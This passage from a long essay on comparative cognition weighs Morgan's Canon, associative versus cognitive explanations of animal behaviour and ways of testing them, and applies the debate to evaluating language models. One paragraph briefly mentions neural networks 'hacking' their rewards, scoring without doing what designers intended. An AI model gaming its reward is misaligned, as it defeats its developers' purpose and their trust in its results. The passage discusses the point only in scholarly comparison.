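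An obvious weakness of this position, which Buckner partly acknowledges, is that there is no agreed way to measure how general a mechanism is, so what one person calls slightly nativist another could call mostly empiricist. He hopes to make the dispute empirical by comparing machines that start with innate concepts against machines that start only with general faculties. He describes present networks as "slivers of rational agents" at best, and does not claim that they are themselves rational.

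In the same way, a researcher could give Lind's simulated raven a memory of the apparatus and a general ability to simulate the results of its actions, without changing its learning rule or giving it an innate idea of a tool. The raven would still learn everything it knew about stones from experience, but unlike the original, it could stop collecting them as soon as it was full.

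## Fourth view: association should not be the default explanation

Lind's simulations show only that ravens *could* have passed the planning tests by association. Under Standard Practice, the simulations still count heavily against the claim that ravens plan, because association is the default hypothesis. Supporters of the fourth view question this advantage, and most conclude that association shouldn't have it.

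### Four versions of Morgan's Canon

Psychologists usually justify the default by appealing to Morgan's Canon, but they use the name for different rules. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes four such rules. The table applies each one to the ravens, assuming that planning and association explain their choices equally well.

| Version | Rule | What follows about the ravens |
|---|---|---|
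| Prohibitive | Never explain animal behaviour by mental states | Planning is not even a candidate |
| Conservative | Accept the least sophisticated explanation that fits the data | They chose by association, at least until new evidence comes in |
| Restraining | Do not accept a sophisticated explanation while a less sophisticated one fits | Nobody should conclude that they planned, or that they didn't |
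| Cautionary | Remember how often researchers have overrated animals | Nothing in particular |

Behaviourists favoured the Prohibitive version in the early twentieth century, but few researchers defend it now. Fitzpatrick objects that it assumes the disputed claim that only humans have mental processes that could explain their behaviour.

The difference between the Conservative and Restraining versions is easy to miss. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes the same difference in the more general principle that simpler theories are better. John Stuart Mill argued that if A is enough to explain an event, there is no point in adding B. Sober calls this a "razor of silence", because it is a reason to say nothing about B. Mill's argument does not support a "razor of denial", which would have us conclude that B is false. Lind's own conclusion about the ravens used the razor of silence, whereas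 his university's press release used the razor of denial.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers made the same leap in 2008. He argued that the evidence for animal metacognition (the ability to think about one's own mental states) could be explained without it, and provisionally concluded that animals lack it. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism". Data that fit both explanations are no reason to believe either one.

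### What Morgan meant

Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, suspects that the Canon is "the most misrepresented statement in the history of comparative psychology". Even careful readers disagree about how to interpret it. Fitzpatrick finds that Morgan sometimes used it to defend a lower explanation and sometimes only to withhold judgement on a higher one, while Sober reads it as a rule for rejecting the higher explanation.

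*Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) traces the rule to two beliefs Morgan held about evolution. He thought that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Suppose that trial and error is enough for a dog to learn to open a gate. A dog that could reason would also be capable of trial and error, so reasoning would bring it no new advantage at the gate, and natural selection would not have favoured reasoning for such tasks. Someone who denies that the dog reasons is then relying on evolutionary theory rather than a preference for simple theories.

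Clatterbuck and Sober think philosophers have been wrong to call this argument fatally flawed, although their main aim is to find its place in Morgan's thought rather than defend it. Evidence from a single gate is certainly not enough to support the argument. Reasoning might have evolved because it helped with other problems, and a dog could then also use it to open the gate. To deny that dogs reason, Morgan would need to show that trial and error was enough for everything that mattered to their ancestors' survival. He would also have to rule out that reasoning arose as a by-product of something else.

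Morgan was also not always the sceptic that later psychologists took him for. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, reports that in a later book he marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer.

### Is association the simpler explanation?

Morgan denied that the Canon was a rule about simplicity, but that is now the dominant reading, according to *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026). But an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. An associative explanation credits the animal with less sophisticated processes, but it may require more assumptions about the animal's past experience. To reproduce the ravens' results, for example, Lind had to assume that each bird had met the useless objects five times without reward.

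The dispute over whether chimpanzees understand what others see shows how hard it can be to weigh these considerations together. In a 2006 experiment, people took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees learned to reach in ways that the people could not detect. Sceptics point out that everyone already accepts that chimpanzees track behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that they also track minds. Their opponents reply that the sceptics need a different story about behaviour for each experiment, whereas a single ability to read minds would explain them all. Sober observes that both sides are appealing to parsimony, since the sceptics propose a simpler process and their opponents a more unified theory.

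Sober does not reject such appeals altogether. He thinks that simplicity matters to truth only where there is some further reason why it should, and one such reason comes from statistics. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit almost any existing data, but it often predicts new data badly because it has fitted the accidents of the old. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to estimate how well a model will predict:

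estimated accuracy = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

This gives association no general advantage. Lind's model has adjustable numbers for the learning rate, β, the starting values and the penalty for acting. A rival model in which ravens plan could have more or fewer.

### How common association is

A better defence is the one Buckner gave of Standard Practice, that association is common and cognition probably rare. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth defends the Canon in much the same way. Put in terms of probability, this is a claim about the odds before the test:

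odds after a pass = odds before × (probability of passing if the animal plans ÷ probability of passing if it only associates)

If a raven would pass 90% of the time whether it plans or relies on association, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds. Someone who thought the odds were four to one against planning before the test should still think so afterwards. A default in favour of association is therefore reasonable if the odds before the test favour it.

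Fitzpatrick doubts that associative explanations are more likely in general. Randy Gallistel has argued for decades that traditional associative models fail to explain even ordinary conditioning experiments. If he is right, their supposed success across the animal kingdom is no reason to think association more likely in a given case. Also, an animal that can learn by association may not be using that ability on a given occasion. People can be conditioned too, but that doesn't show that they pack suitcases by conditioned reinforcement.

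Researchers often don't know how rare cognition is. Carruthers thought that metacognition must be uncommon because it is so demanding, but Fitzpatrick replies that research on it has barely begun. He accepts that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for metacognition. For an ape, however, we should take into account that humans, who are close relatives, certainly have it. The odds vary with the species and the ability, so a blanket rule in favour of association will often lead to the wrong estimate. Halina's encyclopedia entry accepts a similar, limited use of the Canon. If researchers know that a species can learn by association, they may have good reason to rule out that explanation before they claim something more sophisticated.

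### What shared ancestry supports

Relatedness between species can also support a default explanation, though not always the same one. All living birds have wings, and biologists infer that their common ancestor had wings too, since otherwise wings would have had to evolve many times. The primatologist Frans de Waal applies this reasoning to minds. Chimpanzees and humans both comfort their young, and humans do it out of empathy. Fewer evolutionary changes are needed if both species inherited empathy than if the behaviour has a different cause in each species.

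On this argument, parsimony favours the *higher* explanation. Sober objects that people expect too much of the argument. Human empathy makes it more likely that our common ancestor with chimpanzees felt empathy, and so more likely that chimpanzees do, but the probability may still be low. Ravens are much more distant relatives of ours, so the same reasoning gives little support to human-like planning in ravens and rather more to conditioning, which nearly all vertebrates seem to share.

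### Guarding against bias

Many psychologists defend the Canon on the more practical ground that people are too ready to see themselves in animals. Karin-D'Arcy wrote in 2005 that the Canon "pressures comparative psychologists to produce better science". Fitzpatrick asks why they should feel pressure from only one side. For much of the twentieth century, researchers assumed that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. They had little direct evidence for this and were mainly anxious to avoid anthropomorphism, the mistaken attribution of human traits to animals.

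He also thinks treating association as the default has protected it from scrutiny. If a hypothesis is accepted whenever the evidence is unclear, researchers have little reason to find out how much it can explain.

Fitzpatrick's most striking example is Karl von Frisch's discovery that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. Von Frisch took decades to establish this, and throughout that time there was a less sophisticated explanation, that bees followed the scent of those returning to the hive. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch would never have made the discovery if he had accepted the lowest explanation available at the start. This is a good argument against the Conservative version of the Canon, but a weaker one against the Restraining version, since von Frisch could have withheld judgement on the dance and kept investigating.

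Fitzpatrick would replace the Canon with Evidentialism, the rule that nobody should endorse an explanation of behaviour unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether these are higher or lower. Evidence includes anything relevant, such as facts about the animal's brain and its relatives, so an evidentialist can still start out doubtful about metacognition in fruit flies. But when the evidence favours neither explanation, association no longer wins by default. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, the introduction to a journal's special section, is similarly pessimistic about general principles, and attributes the field's stalemate partly to a lack of careful analysis of what the two sides are claiming.

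### The rooks and the trap-tube

Halina (2022), in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She shows what following the default, which psychologists usually call the "null hypothesis", would require of researchers today, and argues that they should abandon it.

Her main example is the trap-tube, a standard test of causal reasoning. The animal sees food inside a transparent tube and has to get it out without losing it in a trap. In 2006 Amanda Seed and colleagues gave eight rooks a tube with one working trap and one decoy that looked similar. Four birds had Tube A, where food could slide over the top of the decoy. The other four had Tube B, where food fell through the decoy's open bottom and the bird could still eat it. Seven of the eight learned to get the food, and all seven then solved the tube they had not used before.

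The birds could not have done this with a rule that fitted only one tube, such as "drop the food into the hole with the open bottom". But in both tubes the working trap had a black disc at the bottom, and the birds might have learned to avoid the disc. Seed and colleagues therefore built Tubes C and D without this trap. They turned the old decoys into working traps and gave the two tubes no useful cue in common. For example, moving the food away from a black circle would work in Tube C but not in Tube D.

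Each of the seven birds had 20 trials with each new tube. Only one, Guillem, solved both. Seed and colleagues tentatively suggested that he might have understood the causes at work, and that the other six probably had not.

### Unlimited associative learning

Guillem's success is hard to explain if association is just learning about particular cues. Halina replies that animals may be capable of a much more powerful kind of association, which the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can learn about new combinations of features, such as a certain shape in a certain colour, connect events that are separated in time, and build on what it has already learned. For example, a dog that knows that a bell means food can learn that a light means the bell. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that almost all vertebrates learn in this way, along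 with some arthropods and some relatives of the octopus. They also propose it as a marker of consciousness.

An animal that can associate anything with anything needs a way to ignore most of what it could learn. A rook at a feeding site could connect its meal with the weather, the colour of the ground or the last sound it heard. According to Ginsburg and Jablonka, animals do this by building a model of their surroundings and using it to predict what they will sense next. They learn when a prediction fails, so they can disregard everything that goes as expected. They also give less weight to errors about unreliable things.

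Young corvids spend a lot of time handling objects. A young rook will find that solid things never pass through each other and that unsupported things fall. Barriers come in many colours, and the rook can rarely predict anything from the colour. Its model should therefore come to include solidity and support but not colour. When the rook later meets a trap-tube, it should learn more easily that food falls into a hole than that food disappears near a black disc. It should also be able to apply what it knows to a tube that looks quite different, as Guillem did.

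Unlimited associative learning would also explain why crows in the studies with stones and water had more trouble with arbitrary cues. Supporters of the causal interpretation took this difficulty as evidence against association.

### Why Halina would drop the default

Her argument runs as follows:

1. Under Standard Practice, researchers must rule out association before they credit an animal with causal reasoning.
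2. Unlimited associative learning is a form of association, and nearly all vertebrates appear to have it, so researchers must rule it out as well.
3. It can explain success with the trap-tube, including Guillem's.
4. So, by the rules of Standard Practice, the trap-tube has not shown that any animal reasons about causes.

Halina thinks researchers should stop requiring that association be ruled out first, rather than design a stricter test.

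She objects that the term "null hypothesis" is misleading. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference, and statisticians have methods for deciding when to reject it. The hypothesis that Guillem used unlimited associative learning is instead a detailed claim about what went on in his brain. We should judge it as we would judge the claim that he reasoned about causes, by whether it fits the data, covers a wide range of cases and makes new predictions.

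She concedes that the associative explanation may be the better supported one, since there is evidence that the rook's relatives have unlimited associative learning and no comparable evidence that they reason about causes. But this only makes it the better of two candidates, and there are probably many more. Researchers who assume there are only two commit what Taylor and colleagues call the "not-A-then-B error" when they infer human-like thought from the failure of an associative explanation. For example, Guillem could have understood that solid objects block each other without understanding gravity, and children seem to learn the two separately. Seed and colleagues have also proposed a "structural knowledge" of objects that falls between association and adult human reasoning.

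A stricter control would rule out one more associative explanation but none of these others. Halina would rather consider more hypotheses and choose among them by signature testing, which identifies a mechanism by its errors, biases and limits.

### Could unlimited associative learning fail to explain anything?

This hypothesis would be of little use if it could explain every result, but it does make some predictions. Arbitrary cues should be harder to learn than causal ones, and an animal should have an advantage with causal problems only if it has experienced the relevant causes. For example, a rook raised with nothing to handle should do no better with traps than with coloured discs.

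The predictions are less firm than they look, because an animal's model may reflect the evolution of its species as well as its own learning. If the deprived rook succeeded, one could say that it had inherited its knowledge of solid objects. Inherited knowledge could also explain why the inexperienced chicks walk around a barrier at the first attempt.

A more immediate problem is that six of the seven rooks failed with Tubes C and D, though all seven must have had months, if not years, of dealing with solid objects. Halina acknowledges that unlimited associative learning makes these failures more puzzling than Guillem's success. She mentions Seed's suggestion that the apparatus may have been too unlike anything in a rook's natural life. That could be right, but if the rook's model explains every success and the strange apparatus explains every failure, the hypothesis would fit any result.

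Such flexibility reduces the support a hypothesis gains from a successful result. Suppose one hypothesis gives success and failure a probability of 50% each, while a more definite rival gives success a probability of 90%. If the bird succeeds, the evidence favours the rival by 1.8 to 1, although both hypotheses "explain" the result. "Causal reasoning" has the same defect when its supporters leave it equally vague, since they too would have to explain why six experienced birds failed.

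The two hypotheses also may not be rivals. The theory that brains work by predicting their input is a well-known account of how animals learn *causal* models, and Ginsburg and Jablonka draw on it. By most standards, a rook that represented hidden causes and used them to solve unfamiliar problems would seem to reason about causes. Halina leaves open whether the hypotheses are rivals, and suggests that researchers might combine them in a hybrid. The default explanation would then no longer be deflationary, because ruling it out would also rule out much of what the test was meant to detect.

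### Which defences apply to machines?

Language models share no ancestors with us, so no argument from ancestry can show that they think as we do, but it doesn't follow that they don't. In an early version of *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro points out that octopuses separated from our lineage more than 600 million years ago and have very different nervous systems, yet we call them intelligent because of what they do. But an octopus that opens a jar has not learned from millions of descriptions of people opening jars. When a machine learns from human writing, that training is a ready explanation for why it resembles us, and it doesn't require the machine to have a similar mind.

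The argument that association should be the default explanation because it is common looks stronger for machines than for animals, since developers know a language model's learning rule and do not have to infer it from related species. But if the third view is right, knowing the learning rule does not settle whether the trained model works by association.

Morgan's evolutionary argument has a rough counterpart in training. Gradient descent favours an internal process only insofar as it reduces error. If shallow regularities were enough to predict all the text in the training data, training would not push a model to develop anything better. Whether they are enough is an empirical question about text, which the Canon cannot settle.

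The worry about bias remains, and it applies fully to machines that talk. Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, begin with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Psychologists found that the horse was responding to tiny movements his owner made unknowingly. Rane and colleagues want AI researchers to borrow five principles from the study of animals, which they illustrate with an experiment on transitive inference. As a safeguard, they recommend Morgan's Canon, which they take to mean that researchers should prefer the simplest possible explanation, such as instinct or learned association, before they credit a model with reasoning.

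Morgan rejected this reading, and it is hard to apply to a language model because it is not obvious which explanation of a correct answer is the simplest. Gilestro notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text probably came to between 4 and 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. The model cannot have stored all that text, but it could have memorised particular passages. "It remembered the answer" may therefore be the simplest explanation in some cases and a far-fetched one in others.

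Rane and colleagues' other advice fits better with Evidentialism. They suggest calling a behaviour "functional" when it meets the outward criteria for an ability but nobody knows the mechanism. Adult meerkats, for example, give their pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow up. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults are aware of what the pups know. A language model that passes tests about other people's beliefs could have "functional theory of mind" in the same sense. Rane and colleagues also insist that tests be fair to the system taking them.

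### An inflated picture of people

Fair tests also require an accurate picture of the humans in the comparison. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of measuring animals and machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Psychologists have compared children sitting on a parent's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind Plexiglas, and then attributed the difference in scores to species.

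Buckner finds the same bias in common criticisms of deep neural networks. One is that networks need far more data than people do. Buckner argues that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes may have had tens of thousands of examples, though common sense might count only one. Human vision takes in at least ten or so distinct images a second, which makes about 6,000 views of the toy in ten minutes, and the brain replays its experiences during sleep. This correction is helpful, but it doesn't close every gap. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, and Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life, so he would have had to replay each one 2,000 times to match that number.

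Critics also complain that networks "hack" their rewards, scoring points without doing what their designers wanted. People do this too. In the video game *Fallout 4*, players discovered they could gain experience by building and dismantling statues of a baseball player, and some kept at it for twelve hours. We blame the game's design for this rather than conclude that the players are incapable of real learning.

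Another complaint is that nobody can see why a network reached its decision, but people's explanations of their own decisions do not always give the causes either. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one of several options, and after a distraction the experimenter hands them a different one. Most readily explain why they chose the option they were handed.

Buckner does not claim that his replies show that networks are like people, and he leaves language aside. He recommends the Canon for the study of machines, but alongside David Hume's principle that if humans and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation should apply to both. Rane and colleagues would have researchers ask whether a model that seems to reason is only associating, and Buckner would have them ask the same about the people it is compared with.

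### Ockham's razor against "mere mimicry"

The later version of Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that parsimony now counts against the sceptics. The trap is a way of protecting a belief from evidence. Someone who is sure that a certain kind of being cannot be intelligent sees it do something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, and reclassifies this as imitation. Gilestro's example is Thomas Jefferson, who refused to accept the accomplished verse of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, as real poetry. Gilestro stresses that the two cases share only the form of the reasoning and that their moral stakes are not comparable.

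His modern examples include a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues on judging the credibility of news sources. Language models agreed with expert ratings of unreliable sources 85% to 97% of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues still warned that the models gave only an "illusion of knowledge", because they relied on statistical associations between words.

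To say that a system merely mimics intelligence, Gilestro argues, is to say that it lacks some further property that real intelligence has. Call this property E. If E makes no difference to what a system does or to how it works inside, then every observation is equally probable with or without it:

P(observations | E) = P(observations | no E)

No evidence could then raise or lower the odds that a system has E, and anyone who denies that a machine has E is repeating a prior belief. Gilestro thinks we should use Ockham's razor to remove such a property. Electrons and genes are unobservable too, but we should keep them because their presence changes what we should expect to see.

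The argument succeeds against anyone who cannot say what difference E would make, but most people who offer deflationary explanations in comparative psychology can say. Lind, for example, proposes a mechanism with consequences that an experimenter can check, such as how a raven behaves after a large meal. Loru and colleagues could defend themselves in the same way if they predicted where a judge that relies on associations between words would go wrong.

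Gilestro asks sceptics to name in advance a measurable result that would change their minds, and to accept the same result as evidence in humans and animals. He does not object to people who do this and remain undecided about whether a model's words have meaning for it, or whether it has goals of its own.

He also holds that what researchers have found inside language models has shifted the default, so that flatly denying their intelligence now requires an argument. He thinks the useful question is which failures would justify no longer calling them intelligent. He defines intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals flexibly in many settings, so someone could agree with him and still doubt that a particular answer came from inference. An evidentialist would be wary of the new default for the same reason as the old one. If a language model could have passed a test either by reasoning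 or by recalling similar text, its passing doesn't favour either explanation.

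## How experiments separate associative from cognitive explanations

Experimenters separate the two kinds of explanation by looking for situations in which an animal that only associates would behave differently from one that reasons, as the trap-tube researchers did with their later tubes. They can create such situations in several ways, but each can give misleading results.

### Control conditions

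Clever Hans was a horse who tapped out answers to sums, including fractions, and his owner believed that he could calculate. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people question Hans without knowing the answers themselves. Hans usually failed these tests, and he also usually failed when he could not see the questioner. A horse that could do arithmetic would not have needed a questioner who knew the answer. Hans stopped tapping when he saw a slight movement that people tended to make as he reached the right number.

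Pfungst's control worked because it removed the cue without changing the sum. If it had also made the sum harder, a horse that could calculate might have failed too.

In *Position*, Rane and colleagues describe a 1967 experiment in which the psychologist D. N. Farrer showed chimpanzees a picture and, after a brief delay, gave them food for picking the matching picture from several. They soon chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Further control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate rules, each for what to choose in one particular case, rather than remembering the first picture and looking for another like it, as a person would. If an experimenter uses only those 17 cases, the chimpanzees' behaviour looks exactly like matching.

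Controls can exclude only explanations that somebody has thought of. When Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture, they had to make sure the monkeys were not judging the total area of the shapes. But if they held the total area constant, pictures with more shapes had smaller shapes, so the monkeys could have used size. Brannon and Terrace ended up with seven sets of pictures, each of which excluded some way of succeeding without judging number.

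### New stimuli, and many of them

An experimenter who uses a transfer test does not have to guess every alternative explanation. If an animal has learned to match, it should be able to match pictures it has never seen, whereas a list of 17 rules for specific cases would not cover an eighteenth.

But what an animal transfers depends on how it was trained. In a 2008 study that Rane and colleagues summarise, Bodily, Katz and Wright taught pigeons to match pictures and varied only how many pictures they used. Pigeons trained with 24 pictures memorised the answers, while those trained with larger sets, of up to 768, came to use a general rule. An experimenter who had stopped at 24 pictures might have concluded that pigeons cannot learn the rule, when those pigeons had not needed it to do the task.

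Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found something similar in small transformers. They trained the networks on 100 different orderings of the same items and varied how unevenly the orderings occurred. When a few orderings dominated, the networks remembered those but did poorly at working out a new ordering from the prompt. When the orderings were equally common, the networks could work out new ones but were worse at remembering old ones. Over a broad range in between, the networks did both well.

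A failure to transfer shows what a learner took from its training, but is much weaker evidence of what it could have learned. Success can also mislead, because a new stimulus may resemble an old one closely enough to trigger the old response. Experimenters who work with pigeons can check for such resemblance because they know which pictures their birds have seen.

### Devaluing the outcome

The experiment that Papineau and Heyes proposed for quail uses outcome devaluation, which tests whether an action depends on the current value of its result. Lind's simulated raven would fail such a test, because it would keep collecting stones after a large meal.

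In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others after eating the free ones. When the rats got the lever back, those that had developed an aversion to the earned pellets pressed it less. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

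Pressing brought no food during this final test, which is essential to the design. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat that pressed out of habit could have tasted one, disliked it and learned to press less.

The result also depends on how much practice the animal has had. Adams reported in 1982 that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. The extra practice had turned pressing into a habit, like driving towards the old office after changing jobs. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that an animal cannot act for the sake of an outcome.

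A rat that passes the devaluation test must have stored something about which food the lever brings, so it cannot work like Lind's model. As with the quail, however, an association between the action and that food would be enough to pass. The test separates habits from goal-directed actions, but whether having a goal in this sense amounts to cognition is a separate question.

### Signature testing

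The designs described so far test whether an animal succeeds under a changed condition. The signature testing that Halina recommends can also distinguish between two mechanisms that both usually produce the right answer, because they may produce errors in different situations.

In transitive inference, for example, someone who has learned an order of items might remember roughly where each item belongs on a mental line and compare the positions of two items. Items far apart on the line are then easy to distinguish. Someone who has just read the premises might instead reason through them one at a time, so a longer chain gives them more chances to make a mistake. The table illustrates the contrast with invented figures. In the middle column, each remembered position has a random error with a standard deviation of one place. In the last column, each step of reasoning succeeds 90% of the time,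 and the reasoner guesses if any step fails.

| Places apart | Accuracy when comparing positions | Accuracy when reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 91% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 83% |

The methods are almost equally accurate at a distance of two places, so a test using only that distance could not distinguish them. Across all four distances, one method becomes more accurate as the distance increases, while the other becomes less accurate.

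Russin and colleagues found both trends in the same people. Forty participants learned the order of seven items from feedback. When they later compared those items from memory, they were more accurate the further apart the items were in the order. When they compared new items with the premises on the screen, they became less accurate and much slower as the distance grew. Similarly, 15 of 18 language models did better at longer distances with familiar facts, such as which country has more people, and worse at longer distances when the prompt gave the heights of invented people.

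A second experiment produced the same reversal with familiar items. People read eight statements about the weights of nine animals and had to answer according to those statements. Animals farther apart in the stated order were easier to compare when that order matched their real weights, but harder when it was shuffled, presumably because people could no longer rely on what they already knew.

These signatures distinguish step-by-step reasoning from comparing stored positions, but they do not show how those positions are represented. As Russin and colleagues acknowledge, either a simple associative mechanism or a richer representation of order could make items far apart in the order easier to compare. Pigeons and monkeys both find such items easier, and Russin and colleagues know of no non-human animal that has shown the opposite trend. So far, this signature provides no evidence that other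 animals deduce step by step, but it cannot show that their choices are merely associative.

Rival mechanisms can also happen to produce the same pattern of behaviour. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, describes two computer models of birds that store food. In one, the bird replays past experiences in its mind. In the other, it only links times and places to states such as hunger. Both models matched what real birds did in the laboratory. One remedy is to compare more of the behaviour, since an algorithm may reach the right solution by different steps from the animal's. In a 2022 study of cockatoos learning to open a puzzle box, researchers fed a bird's sequence of actions into several learning algorithms and compared the algorithms' progress with the bird's.

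### How value transfer produces the right choice

In *Transitive inference in animals*, Allen explains why the standard test of transitive inference, which ends with a choice between B and D, has five items, A to E. With three, A always brings food and C never does, so the animal can pass by picking whichever has brought food. With five, B and D have brought food equally often.

This precaution doesn't rule out value transfer. According to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, an unrewarded stimulus gains value in proportion to the value of its rewarded partner. Suppose it gains a fifth of its partner's value, and each stimulus also has a direct value equal to how often it brings food.

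| Stimulus | Direct value | Value from its rewarded partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.13 | 0.63 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.13 | 0.13 |

B has a higher value than D (0.70 versus 0.63). The animal has not linked B to D through C, and it does not know that the stimuli form an order.

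Allen describes independent evidence that value can transfer in this way. In an experiment by Thomas Zentall and Lou Sherburne, pigeons learned two separate pairs. Choosing A over B always brought food, but choosing C over D brought food only half the time. The birds never got food for choosing B or D, and nothing they had learned put B and D in any order, but they still tended to prefer B to D.

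In the table, the values of C and D differ by only 0.01, yet the animal has to learn to choose C over D during training. With these values and Lind's choice rule, an animal selective enough to pick B over D 80% of the time would pick C over D only about 56% of the time. Value transfer in this simple form therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Other associative models do better by letting the direct values change with the animal's mistakes. However, Wynne's *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance* (1995) reports that the Rescorla–Wagner version failed on some additional tests in which the stimuli had no consistent order. To account for those tests, Wynne needed a "configural" model, which also learns about combinations of stimuli.

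Success on a longer list is harder to explain by value transfer. With seven items, an experimenter can compare C with E, whose neighbours have all brought food equally often. The bonus from A reaches C through B, but it shrinks by four-fifths at each step. On the same assumptions, C's value exceeds E's by only 0.014, a fifth of the gap between B and D. Allen remarks that one can keep appealing to more indirect transfers, but that at some point they become implausible.

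### Setting reward against order

A more direct approach is to give the wrong answer a better history of reward. Suppose an experimenter adds many trials with only D and E, so that D's direct value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. D's total becomes 0.88, well above B's 0.70. An animal that chooses by value should then switch to D. An animal that has put the items in order should still choose B, because the extra trials are consistent with the order it knows.

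*Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* reports that mice given extra training of this kind still chose B over D. In *Transitive inference in pigeons*, Lazareva and Wasserman (2012) tried to measure the associative values themselves. One of their methods was to see how long pigeons kept responding to a stimulus after it stopped bringing food. They measured the values of B and D before and after many extra trials with D and E, and none of the measurements correlated with the birds' choices between B and D. This is a problem for associative models, which say that these values determine the choice, but it is less of a problem if persistence without food is a poor measure of associative strength.

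Extra training does not always separate the two accounts. Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018), in *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, gave pigeons extra trials with C and D, and the birds still preferred B to D. Value transfer can also predict this preference. If C's direct value rises to 0.75, D gains only a little value from C and reaches 0.68, which is still below B's value.

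In a 2004 experiment, Olga Lazareva and colleagues arranged the rewards so that crows should have preferred D to B if they chose by their history of reward. After each choice in training, the crows saw a circle. For one group, its diameter depended on the chosen item's position in the order, and for the other it was always the same. The first group strongly preferred B, while the second showed no clear preference. Crows seem to be able to put items in order, but to do so more readily when the task gives them something to order the items by.

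The strongest evidence against reward as a complete explanation comes from a monkey study, *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys* (2019). Jensen, Alkan and colleagues taught four macaques lists of seven photographs by showing them two photographs at a time. The photograph earlier in the list was always correct, but correct choices later in the list earned more water. The table shows how many drops a monkey would get on average by choosing a given photograph every time it appeared.

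| Photograph | Drops when correct | Average in training, neighbouring pairs only | Average in testing, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| G | never correct | 0 | 0 |

During training, a monkey that preferred whatever had brought the largest rewards would choose F over E, E over D and D over C, and be wrong each time. Jensen and colleagues confirmed this with simulations of Q-learning, in which the learner stores an expected reward for each choice. Whatever settings they used, the simulated learner never exceeded 60% accuracy under this reward scheme, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs. The monkeys did consistently better. Except in the first few sessions, a model in which the photographs were evenly spaced along a line fitted the monkeys' errors better than a model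 based on the rewards.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the monkeys scored close to chance under this scheme on the first presentation of each new pair, before they could learn from the test itself. There were few such trials, and statistical estimates that used the later trials suggested that the monkeys had started above chance. But the best evidence here is their sustained accuracy, which is less like a single act of inference than success on the first presentation would be. Second, the monkeys had done similar tasks for other experiments, so they may already have learned that photographs in this laboratory come in lists.

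The monkeys did better when the larger rewards went to the earlier photographs, so reward size did affect them. This makes it hard for a deflationist to argue that larger rewards would not have misled the monkeys because they valued all rewards equally. Jensen and colleagues think the monkeys used two systems, one that tracks reward and one that tracks order. They admit that the monkeys could instead have learned a set of special rules, but consider this unlikely because all four animals performed so similarly.

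The same laboratory had found earlier that monkeys learn something about lists in general. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) began each new list with a block of trials that used only F and G, so F had an excellent record of reward before the monkeys met the other five items. The monkeys had already learned many such lists, and they came to expect that an unfamiliar item would beat F. F's rewards alone would have led them to expect the reverse, so they must have carried something over from previous lists. Human beginners favoured F only briefly before correcting themselves.

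Results from other species give less support to inference. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* attributes bees' choices in an odour version of the task to association. Even the monkeys may not be doing what people do when told that Leo is taller than Max. Phillips (2022), in *Transitive inference in non-humans?*, points out that animals learn the premises over many rewarded trials, whereas an adult human can take them in at once and draw the conclusion immediately. He proposes marking the correct item in each pair with a red dot, then testing the animal on B and D without the dot. An animal that had learned how the task works should succeed the first time it sees a completely new series.

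### GPT-4o takes the pigeons' test

Rane and colleagues tested one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in two experiments on transitive inference.

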